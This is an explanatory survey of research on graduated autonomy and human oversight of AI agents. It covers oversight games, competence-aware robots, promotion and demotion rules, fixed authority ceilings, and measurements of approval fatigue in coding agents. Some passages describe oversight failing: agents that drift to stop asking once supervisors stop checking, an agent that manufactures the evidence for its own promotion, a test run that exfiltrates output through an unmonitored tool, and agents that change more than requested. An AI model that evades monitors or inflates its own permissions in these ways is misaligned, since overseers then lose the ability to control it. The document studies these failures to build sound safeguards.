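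The guarantee weakens quickly if the players' rewards differ. When each player's private part of the reward is at most κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. Overman and Bayati test a version with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 200, as much as four unsafe actions would cause.

The second theorem assumes a shared reward and at least one pair of policies that never leads to an unsafe action. Among these safe pairs, one has the lowest oversight cost, and neither player can lower that cost by changing only their own policy while keeping the pair safe.

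Neither theorem guarantees that the players will find a safe pair. An agent that always plays and a person who always trusts are also in equilibrium, however many unsafe actions result, because neither can improve the payoff of −50 alone. If only the agent starts asking, nobody responds, and if only the person starts overseeing, the agent still doesn't ask. Either change lowers the payoff to −50.1. The first theorem even applies to a step toward this equilibrium, because once the person has stopped checking, the agent raises both players' payoffs by 0.1 when it stops asking. Learning in a Markov potential game converges to some equilibrium, but it may be this one.

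#### The experiments

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a 10-by-12 grid, then placed lava in three places along its usual routes. The simulated person could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random choice among the safe moves. At first, the agent asked and the person oversaw about half the time, and about 15% of runs or steps involved lava (the paper gives a "violation rate" without specifying which). The rate reached zero within 2,500 training rounds, and by then the agent had learned to ask near the lava. The agent ended up asking, and the person overseeing, on 28% of steps. In the version with different penalties for the two players, the person's penalty for overseeing was ten times the agent's penalty for asking. The agent then asked on about 40% of steps and the person oversaw about 32%, still without violations.

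The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks it to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played the agent and the person, so no human took part. At risky steps, going ahead without oversight had a 70% to 95% chance of causing harm, but the step was always safe if the agent asked and the person oversaw it. On 30 scenarios held out from training, the average reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and the simulated person oversaw 99.8% of them, compared with 3.9% and 2.7% of safe steps.

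Overman and Bayati don't report a violation rate for this experiment, but their figures imply one. The two models failed to coordinate on at most 0.8% of risky steps, so at most about that share led to harm. Early in training, each model intervened at about 85% of risky steps. If their choices were independent, between 19% and 26% of those steps would have caused harm.

This is a large improvement, but on an easy version of the problem. The description of a risky step, which both models read, often states what is missing, for example that the user gave no end time. In *HiL-Bench*, coding agents had to notice missing information themselves, and they usually failed to ask about it. A real overseer may also be unavailable when the agent asks. If that happens often enough, asking no longer benefits the agent, and it has a reason to drift towards the unsafe equilibrium.

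### When full autonomy performs worse

In the off-switch game, a well-informed agent may do better by bypassing an unreliable person. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that an agent can need a person's input even if the person decides worse than chance. Its setting differs in that the agent treats the person's decision as information and is free to overrule it.

In their example, a physician who knows a patient's steroid level, mood and wealth decides at each visit whether to give the patient a drug. A hospital wants to automate the decision but, for privacy reasons, gives the system only the steroid level. The system has an exact model of how the treatments work, but it can't distinguish between the two options because both give a 55% chance of good health when the steroid level is low and a 45% chance when it is high. The better choice depends on the patient's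 mood and wealth, which the system doesn't have.

The physician does see mood and wealth but draws the wrong conclusion from them, and always picks the worse treatment. Patients do well after only 15% to 25% of the physician's decisions. But because the physician's choice depends on mood and wealth, a system can use it to infer which treatment is better. If the system does the opposite of what the physician recommends, patients do well 75% to 85% of the time. In simulations where the systems had to learn from experience, the one that used the recommendation had an average reward of 79, compared with 50 for the autonomous system, 49 for random choice and 19 for the physician.

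In general, the best policy that observes a person's intended action is never worse than the best policy that does not, because the first can always ignore the intention. The two are equally good if the person's decision depends only on things the system also observes. A company deciding whether to remove a person from a decision should therefore ask what that person knows that the system doesn't, as well as which of them has the better record. For example, a programmer who was about to reject an upgrade may have heard in a phone call that a customer has old equipment, which the system couldn't learn from the code.

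*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains how to learn such a policy. The system intercepts the person's decision just before it takes effect, records it as part of the situation, and chooses an action, with some exploration at first. In a bandit problem, this means running a separate upper confidence bound algorithm for each action the person might intend. The paper illustrates this with a casino whose two machines pay out 15% of the time to gamblers who follow their inclinations and 45% of the time to gamblers who go against them. Averaged over inclinations, each machine pays out 30% of the time, so an ordinary bandit algorithm cannot distinguish them. However long it runs, its expected payout rate stays 15 percentage points below that of a policy that uses the gambler's inclination.

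Human input takes time, so Zhang and Bareinboim also limit how often the system may use it. In the medical example, consulting the physician for up to 10% of decisions closes about 11% of the gap between the autonomous system and one that always uses the physician's advice. A limit of 50% closes about 46%, and 90% closes about 88%. The gain is roughly proportional to the physician's time because the system can't predict which patients the advice will help most. The gain would rise faster if the missing information mattered only in cases that the system could recognise.

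This result supports involving humans in decisions, but not giving them control. The best system in the medical example consults the physician at every visit and then does the opposite of what they recommend. This works only while the physician keeps deciding in the same way. A physician who noticed the pattern might start recommending the treatment they didn't want, and the system would then give patients the one the physician preferred, which is the worse treatment.

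## Granting autonomy in steps as evidence accumulates

Ideally, a system would act alone where it has proved reliable and involve a person elsewhere, and the decisions it makes alone would change as evidence comes in. A single limit on how often it may consult a person doesn't allow for this, because it treats every decision alike. Varying autonomy in this way requires *levels of autonomy*, which are modes of operation, each with its own rules for what human involvement an action needs. Feng and colleagues define five levels and leave the choice among them to the developer. Robotics researchers have instead designed systems that learn which level to use, within limits that people set.

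### Competence-aware systems

Connor Basich and colleagues proposed such a design in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). A *competence-aware system* chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. Their example is a robot that delivers packages and meets obstacles such as road crossings and closed doors. It has four levels:

| Level | What the person does | Feedback the robot can receive |
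|---|---|---|
| Human control | Performs the action | None |
| Approval before acting | Answers yes or no before the robot acts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised action | Watches, ready to take over | Override, or none |
| Unsupervised action | Nothing | None |

Each choice carries three penalties: one for the action itself, one for operating at that level of autonomy (such as the wait for a remote operator), and one for the person's time and effort. The robot estimates how likely each human reaction is and picks the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

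Suppose a person needs five minutes to go and open a door, and one minute to answer an AI system's request for approval to open it. If the person refuses, they have to open the door themselves. If the probability of approval is p, asking takes an average of 1 + 5(1 − p) minutes of their time, which is less than five minutes whenever p is above 20%. At 50%, the average is 3.5 minutes.

The system's *competence* is the level that would cost least if it knew the person's true reactions:

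$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; Q\big(s,(a,l);\,\lambda^{H}\big)$$

Here s is the situation, including the level the system used last; a is the action; l is the level; $\lambda^{H}$ gives the true probabilities of the person's reactions; and Q is the expected total cost. Competence in this sense depends on both the robot and the person, so a skilled robot with a nervous supervisor has low competence.

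An *autonomy profile* lists the levels of autonomy that the system may use for each action in each situation, and no plan can go outside it. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a later and fuller account, treats some entries in the profile as permanent, since the law may, for example, forbid a car to drive itself in a school zone. Other entries are tentative, and the system can ask to change them as people get used to it.

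The system must respect a limit even if it doesn't know the reason, which Basich and colleagues count as an advantage. The agent in the previous section that proposed deleting old files attributed every refusal to user error because its model left out the legal duty to keep them. A competence-aware system would learn to expect refusals in that case, even without knowing about the duty.

### Gated exploration

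A robot that has always asked before opening doors has no experience of opening them unsupervised, so it must explore to find out whether that would work better. *Gated exploration* lets it do so only with a person's permission:

1. The system uses its current predictions of the person's reactions to estimate whether a level outside its profile would cost less.
2. If so, it asks the person for permission to use that level for that action in that situation.
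3. If the person agrees, it adds the level to its profile and tries it.
4. It uses the feedback that follows to update its predictions.

A refusal leaves the profile unchanged. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm and the Oversight Game, by contrast, the agent itself decides when to stop asking.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* proves that, under certain conditions, the system becomes *level-optimal* in the limit, meaning that it operates at its competence in every situation. The person's feedback must be consistent, so that the same action in the same situation gets the same reaction apart from some noise, and the system's capabilities must stay the same. The theorem does not limit the harm the system may do while it learns. The only safeguard during that period is the person's permission, which is only as reliable as the person's judgement.

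In simulation, the delivery robot at first asked for approval on 45.8% of its actions and took 41.7% unsupervised. After 150 episodes, it no longer asked for approval and took 87.5% unsupervised. The remaining 12.5% used human control or supervision both at the start and at the end of training. The robot needed about 275 feedback signals, fewer than two per episode. The researchers have since done preliminary tests on a prototype self-driving vehicle, but the main results come from simulations.

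### What the robot learns from its supervisor

The robot learns to predict what the person will allow rather than what it can do safely. If the person wrongly believes the robot can't handle glass doors, they will keep refusing permission, and its learned autonomy level for glass doors will stay low however good it becomes. Trusting the robot too much is more dangerous, because the person will approve actions it does badly and it will learn to stop asking about them.

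In the four-level example, the robot also stops receiving feedback on an action once it performs that action unsupervised. If the person later changes their mind, the robot cannot learn that it should go back to asking. The 2022 version partly corrects this by letting a person who is present override an unsupervised action.

A robot may also learn a low level of autonomy because it overlooks something the person can see. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that judges a crossing only by the number of nearby vehicles, while the person also considers visibility, the time of day and the weather. The person's answers look random based on the number of vehicles alone, so the robot keeps asking.

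Their method treats such inconsistency as a sign of a missing feature. If the person approves half of all door openings, the robot searches the sensor readings it isn't yet using for one that would explain the pattern. It may find that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one. In the earlier arithmetic, with equal numbers of each, asking about light doors and leaving heavy ones to the person cuts the average from 3.5 minutes to 3. Permission to open light doors unsupervised would cut it to 2.5.

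In simulation, a robot with this ability identified the missing features and operated more efficiently than one without it. The method can find only features that the robot's sensors record, so it would not help with the programmer in the previous section, who rejected an upgrade because of something a customer had said on the phone. Feedback can also be inconsistent because a tired supervisor answers carelessly, in which case there is no missing feature to find.

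### Promoting a language-model agent one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), from the company Pheo, gives the most explicit promotion rule for language-model agents. Its agent learns to do a professional's work in that professional's style and has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It starts by only observing, then writes drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and finally works alone under monitoring.

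The first of these steps needs only a person's authorisation. For the others, Weber and Taneja divide a skill's outputs into successive windows of equal size. Let ρ be the share of outputs in a window that needed human correction. The agent moves up a level only if

$$\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3}), \qquad \rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}, \qquad H_{\text{auth}} = 1$$

For an agent to be promoted, its correction rate must be below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a person must have explicitly authorised the promotion. If the developer has a validated automatic quality score, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. The agent is demoted automatically when its correction rate rises above a second threshold or when it meets inputs too different from those it knows. It must then satisfy the whole promotion rule again.

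Under the first condition, a skill that has needed no corrections in any window can't be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A skill with a steady 2% correction rate and windows of 50 outputs would meet the condition only about a third of the time, by chance. The condition measures improvement, but the decision to remove an approval step should depend on how good the work is now.

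A short clean record is weak evidence. Fifty outputs without a correction are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true correction rate of up to 5.8%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean outputs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore calls for a power analysis before an agent is promoted, to calculate how much evidence would reveal the failure rate that matters. Jarmak also recommends a permanent approval requirement for actions where a clean local record can't justify more autonomy. Evidence about one class of action doesn't count towards another. For example, an agent's success at editing documentation is weak evidence that it should be allowed to change a database.

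Few corrections may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and testing them with periodic seeded checks. The problem gets worse after the final promotion, when the reviewer steps in only for exceptions. If the reviewer reads 5% of the outputs and unread ones count as uncorrected, the recorded correction rate can't rise above 5% even if every output is wrong, so it would never reach a demotion threshold of 10%.

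Random spot checks would fix this if the developer calculated the rate from the checked outputs alone. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) includes a level with such checks, between approval of every action and full autonomy. As in the Digital Apprentice, software may lower a skill's level but only a person may raise it. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions need approval regardless of the agent's record. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, patterns of human overrides trigger review and possible demotion.

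Weber and Taneja's pilot compared ways of producing answers, with 40 to 60 prompts for each, and used a language model to grade the quality of the agent's work. Structuring the professional's material raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topic of the requests changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. These scores come without confidence intervals. The pilot did not test promotion or demotion, so there is no evidence yet on whether the promotion rule picks out skills that are safe to leave unsupervised.

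Some measurements show how far a coding agent may be from meeting such a standard. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real sessions between one developer and a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. When the agent marked a to-do item complete after editing, a check had run between the edit and the claim in only 42.2% of cases. They propose that at least 95% of completion claims should have such evidence before agents may run in groups that build on one another's work. The 42.2% figure is generous, because their software detects that a check ran but not whether it passed. The proposed levels are untested.

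### Slow promotion and fast demotion

The Digital Apprentice raises autonomy slowly and lowers it quickly, which seems prudent. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule of this type on 100 simulated records of an agent's condition. The rule combines measures of trust T, stability S and risk R into a readiness score, 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R, which corresponds to one of six levels of authority. The agent moves up one level after its score stays clearly above the boundary for three intervals in a row. It moves down at once if its score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval.

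When the agent's condition deteriorated suddenly, the asymmetric rule cut its authority in the same interval. A symmetric rule, which needed three low scores in a row before a demotion, took two intervals longer. After the agent recovered, the asymmetric rule began restoring authority in 10.7 intervals on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

The asymmetric rule failed when the deterioration was gradual. The scheme numbers its levels of authority from 0 (least) to 5 (most). If the score falls from 0.58 to 0.18 in steps of 0.02, the level it supports falls from 3 to 0, but the agent stays at level 3 because no single step exceeds 0.10. In the simulations, gradual decline left the agent with more authority than its score supported for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals of deterioration, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. When the drop was sudden, the asymmetric rule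 left the agent with too much authority for only 0.8 intervals.

A developer could combine immediate demotion for sharp drops in scores with delayed demotion for persistently low scores. Gradual decline is a realistic danger for a model that changes every few hours, because each version may be only slightly worse than the one before.

### When an update changes the system

The convergence theorem for competence-aware systems assumes that the system's capabilities don't change, but updating a model from feedback is meant to change them. After an update, the 275 signals that justified the robot's autonomy would be evidence about only the old version. The 2020 paper leaves faster relearning after such a change to future work.

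Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, published in July, treat this as a question about permissions. When a user authorises an agent, they have assessed it with a particular model, memory and set of tools, for a particular task. If any of these changes while the permission remains in force, a different agent may inherit it. In their model a grant of authority fixes three things at the start:

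- The *effect ceiling*, B, is the set of effects on the outside world that the agent may ever produce under the grant, such as editing files in one folder.
- The *initial active authority* is the part of B that the agent may use at first.
- The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant survives.

If a change falls outside the envelope, the grant is suspended before the agent's next protected action, even if that action would be harmless. Zhang and Zhang identify six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date:

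| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's control state | New model, instruction, skill or lasting memory | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Its capabilities | New tool, login or network access | Recalculate its authority, then reduce it or request a new grant |
| Delegation | New subagent | Limit the subagent to its own subtask |
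| The phase of the task | From testing code to deploying it | Require a separate step to enter the new phase |
| Trusted material | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track its origin and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A change to the sandbox, approval rules or logs | Stop until an outside authority makes the update |

When the phase changes from testing code to deploying it, the agent may use the same model and tools, but a mistake has much greater consequences.

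### Why evidence can't raise the ceiling

Below the ceiling, authority can move. The agent may give up authority at any time, but it needs evidence of the kind specified in the grant to gain any. If $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ is the authority proposed at time t, the authority that takes effect is

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Suppose the ceiling lets a coding agent read the code, edit it, run tests and upload changes to a trial branch, but the agent starts with permission only to read and edit. After a run of good work, the software proposes letting it also run tests, upload to the trial branch and deploy to customers. The first two additions can take effect. The formula removes the third because it is outside the ceiling, and only a new grant from the user could permit it.

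Zhang and Zhang give two reasons for fixing the ceiling. First, the agent often produces the evidence itself, by running the tests or generating the history that counts in its favour, so it would have partial control over its own permissions if that evidence could raise the ceiling. Second, competence does not make an agent secure, since one that writes excellent code may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

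When an agent's autonomy has a fixed ceiling B, evidence of its performance can be useful without being completely trustworthy, because an attacker who fakes all of it can raise the agent's autonomy only as far as B. But if performance alone can move an agent up a ladder of levels, the security guarantee depends on the highest level it could reach, not its current level. A stronger guarantee needs a condition the agent can't satisfy by itself, such as an independent audit or a person's signature.

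The Digital Apprentice requires human authorisation for each promotion, which is a condition of this kind provided the agent can't forge it. This protects less if the person approves every promotion that meets the numerical criteria, since those criteria depend on the agent's own work. The framework also sets no fixed limit on the agent's authority. At the final level, the agent has full authority over the skill, although automatic demotion can take it away.

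### The proof and its assumptions

The central theorem says that no change to the agent can let it produce effects beyond the ceilings that users have granted. For one action a in state $S_t$, the short proof is a chain of sets:

$$\text{Eff}(S_t,a) \;\subseteq\; \text{Req}(a) \;\subseteq\; P_t \;\subseteq\; B$$

Eff is the set of the action's actual effects, and Req is the set that a monitoring program has verified as the action's request. The first step assumes that the monitor never misses an effect. The second holds because the monitor admits only actions whose requested effects fall within the active authority, and the third follows from the formula for $P_t$.

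The full version covers subagents and rests on five conditions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor never underestimates what the agent could do by combining permitted actions.
3. The monitor applies its admission rules correctly.
4. A subagent never has more authority than its parent, and the chain of delegation is finite.
5. The agent can't alter the monitor.

Each action must also fall entirely under one grant, so that an agent can't combine two narrow permissions to justify something that neither allows. In the proof, conditions 1 to 3 and 5 keep each admitted action's effects within the authority it used, and condition 4 traces that authority back, from subagent to parent, to a ceiling that a user issued. Since this holds for every admitted action, it holds for the whole run.

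Condition 2 is the hardest to meet. Zhang and Zhang show what happens without it. An agent has permission to run local tests, and its software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests so that their output goes to an outside server. The monitor admits this as an ordinary test, and the agent can repeat it any number of times. The same gap could arise with a model that learns from live users, because a vendor may change the model without notifying the user's monitor.

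The theorem also doesn't cover some harms that come from combining permitted actions. Reading a secret and sending an unrelated message may each be permitted, yet together they can leak the secret. How well the ceiling works also depends on where the user sets it, since too high a ceiling offers little protection and too low a ceiling interrupts useful work.

Another practical problem is that active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because evidence accumulates. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because the agent can earn the permission back the same way as before.

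### Earning authority again

Frequent updates raise the question of whether the envelope should cover new models. If it doesn't, an agent like Composer could lose its grant every five hours. If it does, each new version keeps authority that was granted on an earlier version's record. A compromise would keep the ceiling but return the new version to a lower level until it has its own record. Under the Digital Apprentice's rule, with windows of 50 outputs, each promotion would then take at least 200 outputs. With updates every five hours, a skill that the agent uses a few times a day would never leave the lower level. Evidence from before the update could shorten this if the two versions behave alike, but someone would first have to show that they do. Testing new versions before release can supply some of the evidence for that.

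Reductions in an agent's authority also need to apply to actions already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. If a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 and new evidence lowers its trading limit while the order is still in a queue, the authority moves to version 42, and the gateway rejects the order until the agent obtains fresh approval. As in the fixed-ceiling model, authority can recover but can't exceed a limit declared by the person or organisation responsible. It also doesn't automatically carry over when learning changes the agent. In prepared scenarios with a simulated broker, the software rejected outdated orders and reduced and restored authority as intended, but these tests covered a single domain and did not measure whether the approach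 prevents harm.

Zhang and Zhang have no measurements yet, but they propose replaying tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways, and recording how often an old grant persists, how often the agent exceeds it, and how often a harmless change suspends it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, adds combinations of changes that are each permitted but together take the agent outside its original limits. Both would also measure the burden of asking users to authorise the agent again. This burden affects safety as well as convenience, because users who get a new request after every update may start approving requests without reading them.

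## How much control people exercise over working agents

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions protects nobody if the person approves them without looking. Coding agents now have enough users for companies and researchers to measure how closely those users supervise them.

### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and people with around 750 sessions in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks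 a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. This is plausible, but interrupting is only one way to intervene, and a new user who checks each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Part of the difference may therefore come from how heavy users differ from everyone else, rather than from how people's habits change with experience.

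The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to let the agent run.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify its reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. These counts don't show whether it stopped at the right moments. In the *HiL-Bench* tests, a Claude model asked for only a third of the information missing from programming tasks.

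Anthropic can see less of what agents do when other companies build them on its models, because it can't link the agents' separate actions into sessions. It had Claude assess almost a million individual actions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People appeared to be involved less often when the goal was complex (67%) than when it was very simple (87%). Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

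How much autonomy people allow agents depends more on the person than on the type of work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked them to rate the autonomy they gave for 11 activities. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained about 2%. Even for planning, the activity where developers were least likely to grant high autonomy, 13% let the agent work independently.

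### Why approval can become a formality

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

People can approve nearly every request and still be reviewing carefully. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points fewer than someone who approves everything without reading it. When OpenAI tested an automated reviewer on its own staff's use of its Codex agent in March 2026, it approved 99.1% of the actions that needed permission.

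Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, checks each action.

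| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached more prompts may also have been those who clicked through quickly.

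Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than developers whose files are at risk. But real users could do much better than the testers' catch rate of 13.6% and still miss most dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

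Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, so the February figures on approvals reflect the previous default. The agent now goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Prompts can also fail because they don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run whatever code it contains.

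In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% versus 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the actions they still had to approve.

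Although 83% of these developers said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Human reviewers provide another check when an agent proposes a change to a shared codebase. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

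Approvals may have risen and comments fallen because the agents wrote better code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but better code would produce that pattern too. Their stronger evidence is that approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If better code were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more.

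Workload may also have contributed. The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer queues and spent less of that time reading, but they couldn't observe reading time.

### Testing whether human approval works

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks classify an agent's autonomy partly by how well people review its actions. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent belongs in the first of these tiers only if the approval log shows that people actually review its actions. If they approve by reflex, the bank must classify the agent in the more autonomous tier, even if its software still requires their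 approval.

They suggest several measurements:

- how long reviewers take to approve an action
- how often they edit or reject one
- whether the prompt names the specific resource that the action would affect
- how often they catch harmless but materially incorrect actions that the bank has planted and will intercept before they take effect

Review times, edits and rejections are easy to collect but ambiguous. All three may fall because reviewers have stopped paying attention or because the agent has improved. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also appear attentive by waiting ten seconds before clicking.

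Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the bank knows the right answer, but the bank needs many of them to get a reliable result. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Frequent tests may also make reviewers more alert, which is good for safety but makes the result a poor guide to how reviewers perform when the tests stop. The proposal is a working draft and has no results from banks.

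### The case that agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures are a predictable effect of how companies design agents. Users have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Most requests are routine, so users start judging them quickly and find it hard to return to careful analysis when something unusual appears. Over time, they get less practice at the work itself and lose the skill they need to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as it does more of their work.

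The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for loss of skill. Anthropic's planted commands directly demonstrate such lapses, at least among paid testers. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for loss of skill on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies of chatbots, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. None of these sources measures whether a programmer who supervises agents for a year becomes worse at catching their errors.

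Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions during a plan already under way. They accept that better tools would help, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can lead people to agree with the agent. They therefore also recommend changes to how people work, such as recording a judgement before seeing the agent's, taking breaks, rotating between tasks and regularly working without AI. They favour planting errors to test reviewers and giving those who miss them a break or retraining, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

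### Asking only when there is a risk

An agent might do better to ask less often if constant requests wear people out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with 450 people. Each participant supplied real personal information, including some they did not want others to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives.

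The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, the agent needed approval for every message. With full autonomy, it sent every message itself while the participant watched. With *risk-contingent* autonomy, it sent messages itself but held back any that a detector flagged as sensitive until the participant approved them. The researchers also varied whether the agent could access all of the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none of it, which made nine combinations with 50 people in each.

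Having the agent ask only about risky messages (risk-contingent autonomy) reduced privacy concern by 0.79 points and increased trust by 0.49 points on the study's rating scales, compared with having people approve every message (no autonomy). Full autonomy did not differ significantly from no autonomy on either measure. Giving the agent access to sensitive information raised concern and lowered trust, but less so under risk-contingent autonomy. People in the risk-contingent group also felt more in control than those who approved every message, even though they made fewer decisions.

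Participants could feel in control without noticing a leak. Among those whose agent had access to everything, 68% recognised that it had revealed sensitive information when it had risk-contingent autonomy, compared with 62% when it had no autonomy and 58% when it had full autonomy. Each group had only 50 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The detector also missed about one in six of the messages that disclosed something sensitive, and a risk-contingent agent would send those without asking.

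### Can autonomy and control increase together?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a design can provide a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, can set focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the shot, checks the picture and takes another if it is poor. Previews, undo and good monitoring could give people similar control over a coding agent.

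Many developers want this combination. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

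People also seem to exercise more control over plans than over individual commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also let users change the direction of the work before it starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers begin overseeing an agent while they are configuring it and planning the task. But an agent may not follow even a good plan. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they had intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested.

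Previews may help with individual actions too. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey can't show whether inspecting changes makes people more careful or whether people who are already careful are more likely to inspect them.

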